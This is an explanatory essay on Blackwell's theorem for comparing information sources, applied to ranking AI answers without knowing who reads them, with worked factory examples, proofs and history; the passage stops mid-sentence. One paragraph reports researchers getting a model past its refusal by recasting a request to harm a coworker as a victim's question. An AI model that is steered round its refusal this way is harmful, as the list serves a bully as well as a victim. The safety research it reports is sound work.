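# Blackwell's ordering of information sources, and whether AI answers can be ranked without knowing the recipient

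## What does it mean to compare two sources of answers for every possible user?

The comparison of experiments is the study, within statistics and economic theory, of when one source of information is at least as useful as another to everyone who might use it, whatever their purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), the statistician David Blackwell developed the ordering now named after him. Economists later adopted it, and researchers have recently applied it to machine-learning forecasts.

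The problem is practical for an AI system that only answers questions. Its developer has some control over whether it answers bluntly or with stated probabilities, and whether it errs toward alarm or reassurance. The developer has much less control over who reads the answers, and may never find out what those readers did next.

### A factory part and four ways of answering

Suppose a factory part is either faulty or sound, each with probability 1/2. An AI examines the part and reports either "faulty" or "sound" to a person, called the recipient, who then decides what to do with the part. The state is the fact that the answer is about and that the recipient does not know, in this case the part's condition.

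A channel is a table that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible answer. Every row sums to 1, because the AI always gives some answer. An AI that is right 90% of the time in both states has this channel:

| | Answer "faulty" | Answer "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Part is faulty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Part is sound | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Blackwell called this object an experiment and defined it as a collection of probability distributions, one for each state. Economists also call it an "information structure" or a "signal". The version with rows that sum to 1 comes from Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. A blood test, a weather forecast and a language model each have a channel, provided the chance of each answer depends on the state in some fixed way.

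Three more channels will be useful. The 80% channel is right 80% of the time, whether the part is faulty or sound. The "never misses" channel gives the answer "faulty" always when the part is faulty and half the time when it is sound. The "no false alarms" channel gives the answer "faulty" half the time when the part is faulty and never when it is sound.

| Channel | Chance of "faulty" if part is faulty | Chance of "faulty" if part is sound | Probability of a fault after "faulty" | Probability of a fault after "sound" |
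|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Never misses | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| No false alarms | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last two columns give the recipient's posterior, which is her probability that the part is faulty after she reads the answer. Her prior is her probability before she reads it, here 1/2, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. With the never-misses channel, the probability that the part is faulty and the answer is "faulty" is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The probability that the part is sound and the answer is "faulty" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The answer "faulty" therefore has probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and her posterior after reading it is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

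The prior matters as much as the table. In an example from Liang, 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test for it is right 95% of the time whether or not a person has it. A positive result raises the probability of the condition to only about 16%, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the few sick ones.

A channel describes how a source answers in every state, so you learn very little about it from a single answer. When the answer is "faulty", there is a one-in-three chance that the part is fine if the answer came through the never-misses channel, and no chance if it came through the no-false-alarms channel. To interpret the answer, the recipient has to know how the AI would have answered if the part had been fine. Asking whether one AI is more informative than another therefore means comparing two whole tables, including the entries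 for situations that did not occur.

### What a channel is worth to one recipient

A decision problem is a set of actions together with a payoff for each action in each state. For example, an inspector can scrap the part or ship it. She gets 1 if she scraps a faulty part or ships a sound one, and 0 otherwise. Without the AI, her expected payoff is at most 0.5. With the 90% channel, she follows the answer and is right nine times in ten, so her expected payoff is 0.9. The value of the channel to her is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

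By the same calculation, the 80% channel is worth 0.3 to her. The channel that never misses and the channel that never gives a false alarm each let her choose correctly three times in four, so each is worth 0.25.

In general, write θ for a state, s for an answer, a for an action, p(θ) for the prior, σ(s|θ) for an entry of the channel's table and u(a,θ) for a payoff. The value is

$$V=\sum_s \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\sigma(s\mid\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

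In the first term, the maximum is inside the sum over answers because the recipient picks her action after reading the answer. In the second term, she must pick one action for all occasions. The value is never negative, since she can take that same action whatever the AI reports.

The inspector's colleague makes aircraft parts. He loses 5 if he ships a faulty part, 1 if he scraps a sound one, and nothing if he chooses correctly. Gans (2026) uses a problem of this form in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, and the best rule is a threshold. The colleague should scrap a part whenever the probability of a fault is at least 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. After a "sound" answer from the 80% channel, that probability is still 0.2, so he scraps the part, as he would have with no AI. The channel has no value to him because its answers change his beliefs about every part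 but never change what he does.

The 90% channel does help him. After a report of "sound", the probability of a fault is 0.1, which is low enough to ship. His expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the channel is worth 0.2 to him.

### From one recipient to all of them

Both inspectors value the 90% channel at least as highly as the 80% channel, but for some pairs of channels, recipients disagree about which is worth more. In Blackwell's ordering, one channel dominates, or Blackwell-dominates, another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem, and so to every recipient. This is equivalent to the second channel being a noisier copy of the first. If neither channel dominates the other, the two are incomparable.

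The definition in Blackwell's 1951 paper, which he took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, looks different at first. Any rule that turns answers into actions has a list of expected losses, one for each state, such as one for faulty parts and one for sound parts. Under this definition, which uses no prior, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every list of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first.

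The comparison can leave out the user's prior without losing generality. In the formula for value, the prior and the payoff appear only as a product, so a smaller p(θ) has the same effect as smaller stakes in state θ. Someone who thinks faults are rare but ruinous can therefore rank channels exactly as someone who thinks faults are common but minor does. If one channel is at least as valuable as another for every set of payoffs at one prior, the same is true at every other prior, as long as the first prior gives each state some chance (a result that Liang leaves as an exercise). The factory example uses even odds only for convenience.

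Comparing sources for "everybody" assumes that every recipient is Bayesian, meaning that she knows the channel, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected payoff. This is a large assumption, because real people may do none of these things.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, and practised with a neural network that was about 94% accurate. Some saw the network's original, rather cautious probabilities. Others saw recalibrated probabilities, which were closer to 0 and 1 and matched the network's real accuracy, and a third group saw only a category. If recalibration only relabels the probabilities one for one, a Bayesian who knows how they correspond can translate either version into the other, so both are equally useful to her. But when the researchers later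 tested the novices without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. The test doesn't show how well people would have decided with the AI in front of them, but it gives us reason not to assume that an ordering for Bayesians is also an ordering for the public.

### Why compare without knowing the recipient?

The most obvious reason to compare sources for every possible user is commercial. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a provider that must deploy one of several forecasting models without knowing the payoffs of its downstream users, and the usual scores can mislead it about which model to choose.

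In their example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies, but it gives no information about which days will be rainy. Another forecaster announces 0% or 100% on 99 days in 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days it announces 49% when the true figure is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, yet users who take its forecasts at face value do at least as well with it as with the constant forecast in every decision problem. A provider that chose between the two by calibration alone would therefore choose the uninformative one.

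Even if a provider could survey its users, the results would go out of date. Gans points out that regulations and safety policies change, that organisations revise their priorities, and that users differ to begin with. The paper compares two designs. In the first, the developer trains a model with a particular set of error costs built in. In the second, the developer trains it to report probabilities and each user applies a threshold, as the aircraft inspector did. Building in the costs can make the model blur distinctions that another user needs, and later processing cannot recover them. Under certain conditions on the training objective, the second design is therefore at least as good for every user who maximises expected payoff. Gans notes that these conditions can fail under common ways of weighting errors. The advantage can also reverse for users who find it hard to work out a threshold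 themselves.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same reasoning to recommend Blackwell's comparison to people who evaluate AI explanations without knowing the payoff function. In *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) also start from the choice between prediction algorithms, but they warn that few pairs of sources can meet Blackwell's standard.

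The problem of the unknown recipient also comes up in safety research. An old proposal for getting the benefits of a capable AI without letting it act is to build one that only answers questions, often called an oracle. But as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, its answers still affect the world, because they inform the decisions of users who do act.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed current argument for such a system. It proposes training a predictor to approximate Bayesian probabilities for statements about the world, while never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Under the paper's assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in its own right. The paper explicitly sets aside misuse by people who use honest answers to do harm.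 An argument that also covered the effects of the answers would have to hold for unknown readers, and would have to distinguish an answer's usefulness to the recipient from its influence over them.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) is about how much trouble an unknown reader can cause. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote as someone who feared a coworker was planning to do this to them and wanted to know what to expect, it gave them a list with examples, though a bully can send that message as easily as a victim can.

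Their main theorem shows this for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an AI's public advice always lets a defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets an attacker work out his, provided he can compute whatever she can and can also solve systems of linear equations. In most such games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find his own by solving a set of linear equations.

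A smaller example of theirs shows the size of the loss. Treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. If both find it, they split it. With no advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she expects three quarters, a gain of one quarter. If the attacker hears the answer too, she expects half again, so the answer gains her nothing.

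The value formula does not include this second player. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, the attacker knows that an AI will privately inform the defender and changes his plan accordingly. Her payoff is 2, compared with 3 if there were no AI. Blackwell's ordering covers every possible recipient, but it considers each one separately and assumes that the world does not react to what she has been told.

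## What does Blackwell's theorem say, and why is it true?

There are infinitely many decision problems, so you can't show that one channel dominates another by checking them one at a time. Blackwell's theorem reduces the task to checking, from the two tables, whether you can produce the second channel by adding noise to the first.

### The statement

Let P and Q be the tables of two channels about the same states, with a row for each state and a column for each answer. The two channels may have different numbers of answers. To garble P, someone takes each answer it gives and replaces it, possibly at random, with one of Q's answers. A third table, G, describes how. It has a row for each answer of P and a column for each answer of Q, and each entry is the probability of replacing the one with the other. The entries are never negative and every row sums to 1. Q is a garbling of P if some such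 G gives Q = PG, or, written out for an answer t of Q and a state θ,

$$Q(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s P(s\mid\theta)\,G(t\mid s).$$

G does not contain θ. Whoever adds the noise sees the answer but not the state.

A recipient's rule can also be written as a table, D, that gives the probability that she takes each action after each answer. Then PD gives the probability of each action in each state, which is her state-to-action rule. She can achieve any such rule with a perfectly accurate channel, but with a useless one her action probabilities must be the same in every state.

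Liang states the theorem in five equivalent forms, for finitely many states and answers:

1. P is worth at least as much as Q in every decision problem and at every prior.
2. Q is a garbling of P.
3. For every finite set of actions, P makes achievable every state-to-action rule that Q makes achievable.
4. At any prior, the posteriors from P are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from Q. This means that you can get the first set of posteriors from the second by splitting each posterior into several that average back to it.
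5. At any prior, every continuous convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average with P as with Q. Mathematicians call this dominance in the convex order.

### From 90% to 80%

Suppose a clerk in the factory passes on the answers of the 90% AI and flips one in every eight at random. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7/8&1/8\\1/8&7/8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

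When the part is faulty, the reader can receive "faulty" in two ways. Either the AI was right and the clerk left its answer alone, which has probability 0.9 × 7/8 = 0.7875, or the AI was wrong and the clerk flipped its answer, which has probability 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125. These add up to 0.8, and the same calculation works for a sound part, so the 80% channel is a garbling of the 90% channel. To reduce accuracy from q to q′ (with q above one half and q′ no lower than one half), the clerk flips the answer with probability (q − q′)/(2q − 1).

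The reverse is impossible, because with q = 0.8 and q′ = 0.9 the formula gives the clerk a flip probability of −1/6. The 80% table is invertible, so no other G would work.

The clerk doesn't have to exist. Two companies may have built the two AIs separately, from different data, and the 80% channel is still a garbling of the 90% channel, because the definition depends only on the two tables. Liang warns that the definition doesn't specify how the two answers are related when both AIs examine the same part. If their errors are independent, the weaker AI's answer adds information even for a person who already has the stronger AI's answer. This will matter for recipients with other information.

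Sometimes a developer adds the noise on purpose. An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, has an example with three answers, which we can label "faulty", "unsure" and "sound":

| | "Faulty" | "Unsure" | "Sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part is faulty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Part is sound | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Now suppose the developer makes the AI choose an answer by coin toss whenever it would have said "unsure". The resulting channel is right 75% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. It is a garbling of the original, so no Bayesian recipient can prefer it to the original.

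Some recipients do equally well with either version. The first inspector, who only wants to be right as often as possible, is right 75% of the time with both. The aircraft inspector does better with the three-answer AI, because he ships only when the probability of a fault is below about 0.17. After "sound" from the three-answer AI, that probability is 1/7, or about 0.14, so he ships, and the AI's answers are worth 0.05 to him. After "sound" from the blunt AI, the probability is 0.25, so he scraps everything and the answers are worth nothing to him.

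Two different tables can also be garblings of each other, in which case Blackwell's ordering ranks them as equal. For example, an AI that is wrong 90% of the time is exactly as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because a recipient who knows the table can reverse every answer. This equality depends heavily on the recipient knowing the table.

### Why noise never helps

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose Q = PG, and a recipient with Q uses some decision rule D. If she gets P instead, she can garble each answer according to G and then apply D to the result. Her state-to-action rule is then (PG)D = QD, so the probability of every action in every state is unchanged. Her expected payoff is therefore unchanged too, whatever her payoffs and prior.

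With P she can therefore do at least as well as with Q, and usually better, by not adding the noise. The inspector with the 90% AI could flip one answer in eight at random and be right 80% of the time, but she would be right 90% of the time if she left the answers unchanged.

The rule she gets by this method may be random, while the value of a channel is calculated using a single best action after each answer. This makes no difference to the comparison, because the expected payoff from a random choice is an average over the actions she might take, and the best of those actions does at least as well as the average.

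### Why nothing except noise will do

The other direction says that if P is worth at least as much as Q to everybody, then some garbling turns P into Q. This is harder to believe, because one can imagine P being better for everyone in some way that has nothing to do with noise.

The case of two states and two actions can be drawn in a square. Two numbers describe any state-to-action rule: f, the probability of scrapping a faulty part, and s, the probability of scrapping a sound one. Each rule is a point (f, s) in the square. With the 90% AI, an inspector has four rules that involve no randomness. She can scrap no parts (0, 0), scrap every part (1, 1), follow the AI (0.9, 0.1), or do the opposite (0.1, 0.9). By randomising among these rules, she can reach every point of the parallelogram with these four corners, and no other point.

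An inspector who follows the 80% AI is at (0.8, 0.2), inside the parallelogram. The never-misses AI also flags half the sound parts as faulty, so an inspector who follows it is at (1, 0.5). That point is outside the parallelogram, so the never-misses channel is not a garbling of the 90% channel.

Because the point is outside the parallelogram, a straight line can separate the two, and we can use that line to find someone who prefers the never-misses channel. The quantity 5f − s equals 4.5 at the point (1, 0.5), while its maximum in the parallelogram is 4.4, at (0.9, 0.1). Half of 5f − s is the aircraft inspector's expected gain over shipping everything, since scrapping a faulty part saves him 5 and scrapping a sound one costs him 1. He can gain 2.25 with the never-misses channel, at most 2.2 with the 90% channel, and 2 by scrapping everything without any AI. The never-misses channel is therefore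 worth 0.25 to him and the 90% channel 0.2, although the first inspector ranks them the other way round.

The general proof uses the same argument in more dimensions. This version slightly condenses the one in Liang's notes, which draws on de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018).

Let the available actions be the answers of Q, so that a recipient "obeys" Q by taking the answer she receives as her action. Her state-to-action rule is then the table Q. Let K be the set of tables PD that she can achieve with P, where D ranges over all possible rules.

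K is convex because a mixture of two rules is also a rule, so a mixture of two achievable tables is achievable. K is also closed and bounded, because the rules D form a closed and bounded set and PD varies continuously with D. If Q belongs to K, then Q = PD for some rule D. The rows of D sum to 1, so D is a garbling table, which proves the theorem in this case.

Suppose Q is not in K. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can cut off any point outside a closed convex set from that set. In this case there must be numbers v(t,θ), one for each answer and state, such that

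$$\sum_{\theta,t} v(t,\theta)\,Q(t\mid\theta)\;>\;\sum_{\theta,t} v(t,\theta)\,(PD)(t\mid\theta)\quad\text{for every rule }D.$$

We can treat v(t,θ) as the payoff from action t in state θ, for a recipient who thinks the n states equally likely. Her expected payoff is 1/n times the left-hand side if she takes the action Q outputs, and 1/n times the right-hand side, which is smaller, however she uses P. Her payoff with neither channel is the same in both comparisons, so Q is worth more to her than P. This contradicts our assumption that P is worth at least as much as Q to everybody, so Q must be in K.

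The proof needs the assumption only for recipients who think all states equally likely and who choose among as many actions as Q has answers. Only their payoffs vary. The point of Perez's (2017) result in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* is similarly that the action set and the prior can stay fixed while only the recipient's utility changes.

### One garbling for every problem

A recipient who finds P at least as good as Q in every decision problem may use P differently in each one. Yet by the theorem, a single garbling of P reproduces Q in all of them. This is odd, though the geometry can hide it, and it raises the question of where the single garbling comes from.

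*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) answers this with a proof from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick. The proof uses a game between two players, an opponent and a garbler. The opponent attaches an action to each answer of Q and chooses that action's loss in each state, between 0 and 1. The garbler chooses G. The opponent's score is the recipient's total loss across the states when she uses the garbled channel PG, minus her total loss when she uses Q.

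If P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, then a garbler who sees the losses first can always keep the score at or below zero. The garbler only has to replace each answer of P with the answer of Q that matches the recipient's best action. So far, the garbling depends on the losses.

But this is a zero-sum game in which both players choose from convex sets and the score is linear in each player's choice, so it has an equilibrium, and the garbler does no worse by moving first. A single table G therefore keeps the score at or below zero for every choice of losses. If some answer in some state were more likely under PG than under Q, the opponent could make the score positive by assigning a loss of 1 to that answer in that state and 0 everywhere else. So no entry of PG exceeds the corresponding entry of Q. Since the rows of both tables sum to 1, no entry can be smaller either, and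 PG = Q.

### What noise does to beliefs

The remaining forms of the theorem concern the recipient's posteriors. If the prior is 1/2 and a reader receives "faulty" from the clerk who flips one answer in eight, the AI's own answer was "faulty" with probability 7/8 and "sound" with probability 1/8. Had she seen that answer directly, her posterior would have been 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Her actual posterior is the weighted average of the two: 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8.

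Garbling always pulls beliefs together, because the posterior after a garbled answer is a weighted average of the posteriors that the original answers would have produced. The weights are the probabilities of those original answers given the garbled one. In reverse, a posterior of 0.8 splits into 0.9 with probability 7/8 and 0.1 with probability 1/8, while 0.2 splits into 0.9 with probability 1/8 and 0.1 with probability 7/8. This splitting is the mean-preserving spread, and the average posterior equals the prior both before and after it.

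A convex function has a graph that never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, its average over several points is at least its value at their average. If P's posteriors are a spread of Q's, then no split lowers the average of a convex function, so P dominates Q in the convex order.

In any decision problem, each action gives the recipient an expected payoff that is a straight line in x, her probability of a fault. She picks the action with the highest payoff at x, so her best expected payoff is the maximum of several straight lines, which is a convex function. For the first inspector it is the larger of x and 1 − x, a V shape with its lowest point at 1/2. Its average is 0.9 over the posteriors from the 90% channel and 0.8 over those from the 80% channel, as before. Because the function is convex in every decision problem, if P dominates Q in the convex order, P is worth at least as much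 in every decision problem. By the hard direction, Q is then a garbling of P, which connects all the forms of the theorem.

No single number can capture the convex order, because it would rank every pair of channels, and the Blackwell ordering leaves some pairs unranked. For example, dominance implies a higher variance of the posteriors, because squaring is convex, but the converse is false. At even odds, the posteriors from the 90% channel have variance 0.16 and those from the never-misses channel about 0.08, yet the aircraft inspector prefers the never-misses channel.

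The convex order covers so many functions that it also settles comparisons that don't involve actions. QuantEcon describes a criterion, proposed by Morris DeGroot in 1962, that lets any concave function of beliefs (one that never bends upwards) measure uncertainty. Shannon's entropy is the best-known example. P Blackwell-dominates Q exactly when, by every such measure, P leaves the recipient with no more expected uncertainty than Q does.

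Pruss (2025) reaches the same result by considering accuracy. A scoring rule scores the probabilities a forecaster states, and it is proper if she can expect the best score by stating what she believes. Convex functions correspond to proper scoring rules. So a person who only wants accurate beliefs, and will never act on an answer, prefers P to Q under every proper scoring rule exactly when everyone who does act would accept P in place of Q.

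The posterior form also shows how little the wording matters to an ideal reader. Blackwell proved in the 1951 paper that every experiment is equivalent to a "standard experiment", whose outcome is the posterior calculated from even prior odds. For a Bayesian with a question about one part, an AI that answered only "80%" would be exactly as useful as one that wrote a page of analysis leading her to the same probability. If her prior is not even, she can combine it with the stated figure by Bayes' rule. People who are not Bayesian may get more or less from the page than from the figure alone.

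### Why the condition contains no prior

The equation Q = PG contains only the probabilities of answers in each state and the garbler's table. It doesn't include anyone's beliefs about how common the states are, so two people with very different priors must agree on whether it holds. The set of achievable state-to-action rules doesn't depend on priors either, so they must agree on that too.

The value of a channel does depend on the prior, but only through its product with the payoffs, so a test at one prior p₀ is enough. To carry the result over to a recipient with another prior p and payoffs u(a,θ), rescale the payoffs:

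$$u_0(a,\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}\,u(a,\theta).$$

A person with prior p₀ and payoffs u₀ gets the same expected payoff as the recipient from every rule, so the two rank P and Q the same way.

The formula divides by p₀(θ), so no state may have probability zero. Suppose some parts are counterfeit and two channels differ only on those parts. For a counterfeit part, one channel always outputs "counterfeit", while the other has the same output probabilities as for a sound part. Under a prior that rules out counterfeits, the channels tie in every decision problem, and you would wrongly conclude that each dominates the other.

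Blackwell showed that the comparison doesn't require even the recipient to have a prior. Suppose she has no probabilities for the states and judges each rule by its expected loss in the state where it does worst. If P allows a worst-case loss no higher than Q does in every decision problem, then P dominates Q in the original sense. To prove this, we take the rule based on Q that does best for a given set of weights on the states, and subtract its expected loss in each state from the loss of every action in that state. The rule now has an expected loss of 0 in every state. By assumption, some rule based on P has a worst-case loss of at most 0 in the shifted problem, so its weighted average loss is also at most 0. Undoing the shift changes both rules' weighted averages by the same amount, so P does at least as well as Q for those weights.

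### How the theorem came about

Both the question and the definition by lists of expected losses came from H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman. QuantEcon dates their work to 1949. Blackwell cited it only as a private communication in his 1951 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a symposium held at Berkeley in the summer of 1950.

Blackwell added the connection with noise. In statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if the full data contain nothing further about the unknown quantity. Blackwell extended this idea to pairs of experiments. He called one experiment sufficient for another if a random procedure can turn the outcome of the first into an outcome with the right probabilities for the second, which means that the second is a garbling of the first. In his 1951 paper, he proved that a sufficient experiment is always at least as informative as the other.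 He proved the converse only for two states, and stated that the general answer was not known.

With two states, a posterior is a single number, and the distribution of posteriors can be drawn as a convex curve. The more informative experiment's curve is nowhere below the other's. In his proof, Blackwell raised the lower curve towards the upper one in steps. At each step he took a tangent to the upper curve, found the two points where it crossed the lower one, and moved every belief between those points to one or the other without changing the average, which is a mean-preserving spread. He then used Joseph Doob's theorem about random sequences to show that the infinitely many steps amount to one spread. The construction has no obvious counterpart for three states, where a posterior is a point in a triangle.

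Sherman pointed out that the results for two states and finitely many outcomes were already in *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, though "somewhat disguised".

Sherman and Charles Stein then separately proved the converse for experiments with finitely many states and outcomes, which is the version proved above. In his 1953 paper, Blackwell gave a new proof, removed the restriction on outcomes, and introduced weaker comparisons based only on decision problems with a fixed number k of actions. For two states, these are equivalent to the full comparison, and all of them depend only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Some writers credit all three men, as van Rooyen (2025) does in *On Experiments* by calling the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

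Economists have since found shorter proofs. *A Simple Proof of Blackwell's 'Comparison of Experiments' Theorem* (Crémer, 1982) is five pages long. De Oliveira's article is six, but its argument extends to information that arrives over time, where the garbler may use only the answers received so far. It also extends to information spread among several people, where each person's answer has to be garbled separately.

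## How can one tell that one channel is a garbling of another?

Sometimes you know how a developer produced one answer from the other, and that is enough to tell whether one channel is a garbling of the other without any numbers. Otherwise, you need both channels' tables and a calculation.

### Answers made from other answers

A restricted answer is a garbling of the original when it depends on the state only through the original. Given the original answer, the probability of each restricted answer must be the same whether the part is faulty or sound. In terms of random variables, the state, the original answer and the restricted answer form a Markov chain. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) uses random variables to restate Blackwell's theorem.

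Suppose an AI writes a page about each part, and a program extracts the verdict and shows the reader only "faulty" or "sound". The verdict is a garbling of the page because the program uses only the page to produce it. G has a row for every possible page, with a 1 under the extracted verdict and a 0 under the other. The same reasoning covers a program that cuts every answer off after 100 words, redacts all the numbers, or rounds a stated probability to the nearest 10%. It also covers a program that adds random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the part. Chaining such steps also produces a garbling, because the product of two garbling tables is another garbling table.

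*Explanations are a Means to an End* reports an experiment with truncated lists. The researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, to list the most important features for each text. The task was to tell which of the two models was at work. A list of one feature is a truncation of a list of three, so an ideal Bayesian can never do worse with the longer list. The researchers estimate that her payoff rises up to three features and then levels off. Qwen3-14B, a language model that stood in for a human judge, was no more accurate with one feature than with none, but was four percentage points more accurate with five.

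An AI told to answer in one word examines the part again and composes a new answer instead of cutting the page short. The new answer can depend on the part in ways that the page did not, and could even be more accurate. The same is true of a separately trained yes/no model, even one trained to imitate the AI that writes pages, because it has its own access to the part. These answers may still be garblings of the page, but one can tell only from the tables.

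A filter that uses its own evidence can make answers more informative, even if it only deletes them. For example, an AI might ignore the part and answer "faulty" or "sound" by coin toss. Its answers then go through a filter that has a record of the part's true condition and blanks out every correct answer. Readers see a blank half the time and a wrong answer the other half. A reader who knows how the filter works can reverse the wrong answers and be certain of the part's condition in those cases. An inspector who only wants to be right as often as possible goes from being right 50% of the time to 75%.

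The same thing can happen with a more realistic filter. Suppose a filter changes the 80% AI's "sound" to "faulty" whenever a separate camera detects a crack, and the camera detects cracks in half of all faulty parts and no sound ones. If the camera's detections are independent of the AI's errors, the chance that a faulty part is called "faulty" rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The chance that a sound part is called "faulty" stays at 0.2, so the filtered channel dominates the original.

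In both cases the change to the answer varies with the state, whereas a garbling adds the same noise in every state (Cheng and Kim 2024, *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*). A channel with state-dependent noise can be more informative than the original, less informative or incomparable with it, so you have to calculate which.

This makes post-processing harder to judge when it is done by a language model than by a simple program. When the model summarises a report on one factory part, the report is its only information about that part. But when it summarises an answer about whether a chemical is toxic, its training data may have covered the chemical, and the summary may silently correct a mistake in the answer. The summary then depends on the truth partly through the model's training, so it need not be a garbling of the answer.

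If a program computes the yes/no answer from the page, which the tables cannot show, a reader who has the page gains nothing by also getting the yes/no answer. Börgers calls such an answer redundant, and distinguishes redundancy, which depends on how the two answers occur together, from informativeness, which depends only on the two tables. For example, the 80% AI is a garbling of the 90% AI, but its answer need not be redundant.

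### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

The same reasoning applies to AI explanations. Suppose a doctor has an X-ray and an AI's prediction, and a program uses them to compute an explanation, such as a map of the regions that mattered most. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that if the doctor is an ideal Bayesian, she gains nothing from the explanation in any decision problem. She could run the program herself, so all three together are a garbling of the X-ray and the prediction. She could also ignore the explanation, so the X-ray and the prediction are a garbling of all three. Because each set is a garbling of the other, the two have the same value.

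By the same argument, an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from the AI's prediction either if she has everything that the AI used as input, such as the same X-rays. This result depends on her being an ideal Bayesian, which requires her to know how probable every possible X-ray is with and without the disease.

People fall short of this in at least two ways that an explanation can help with. A doctor may take in only a noisy version of the X-ray, and the explanation can easily give her what she missed. Or she may have reasonable beliefs but choose badly, and the explanation can help her judge whether this particular prediction is right. To do that, she needs some idea of how X-rays or predictions relate to the disease. Without it, she can't evaluate an explanation and would have to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

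The researchers also reanalysed earlier experiments. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting important words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, showing similar examples raised it by about 8, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights carry no information about the review, so much of the benefit may have come from people making better use of information they already had. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's own decisions there already captured nearly all the useful information in the explanations.

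### Calculating with two states

When there are two states and two answers, one can test for garbling with the parallelogram from the proof of Blackwell's theorem. If a channel outputs "faulty" with probability f for a faulty part and s for a sound one, its parallelogram has corners (0, 0), (f, s), (1, 1) and (1 − f, 1 − s). The channel dominates another exactly when the other channel's point (f, s) lies inside this parallelogram or on its edge. By this test, the 90% AI dominates the 80% AI but not the never-misses AI.

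Blackwell gave an equivalent test in 1951 that doesn't need a drawing. It compares the two posteriors that each channel produces from even prior odds. One channel dominates the other exactly when its higher posterior is at least as high and its lower posterior is at least as low. The 90% AI has posteriors 0.9 and 0.1, and the never-misses AI has 2/3 and 0. The two are incomparable because 0.9 is higher than 2/3 but 0.1 is not as low as 0.

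Blackwell used this test to decide whom to sample in a survey. In a factory version of the problem, 10% of parts are scratched and 30% are cracked. If the two defects are unrelated, 3% of parts have both, but an engineer suspects the true figure is 5%. She can take a part from the scratched, unscratched, cracked or uncracked group and check it for the other defect.

| Group she samples from | Chance of the other defect if unrelated | Chance of the other defect if linked | Lower posterior for a link | Higher posterior for a link |
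|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| Cracked | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.481 | 0.625 |
| Uncracked | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.417 | 0.508 |
| Unscratched | 0.300 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.508 |

Sampling scratched parts dominates every other choice, while sampling cracked parts and sampling uncracked parts are incomparable. Blackwell proved that sampling from the rarest of the four groups is always best.

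It is easy to assume that a test can dominate another only if it both detects more cases and raises fewer false alarms. That is enough for dominance, but it isn't necessary. Weber (2010), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, makes this mistake. He describes a medical test that detects 60% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy ones, and another that detects 70% and clears 55%, and calls them incomparable. But the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.33 for the 60/80 test and 0.61 and 0.35 for the 70/55 test, so the 60/80 test dominates. To imitate the 70/55 test, a doctor with the 60/80 test could keep 95% of the positive results and change 32.5% of the negative ones to positive:

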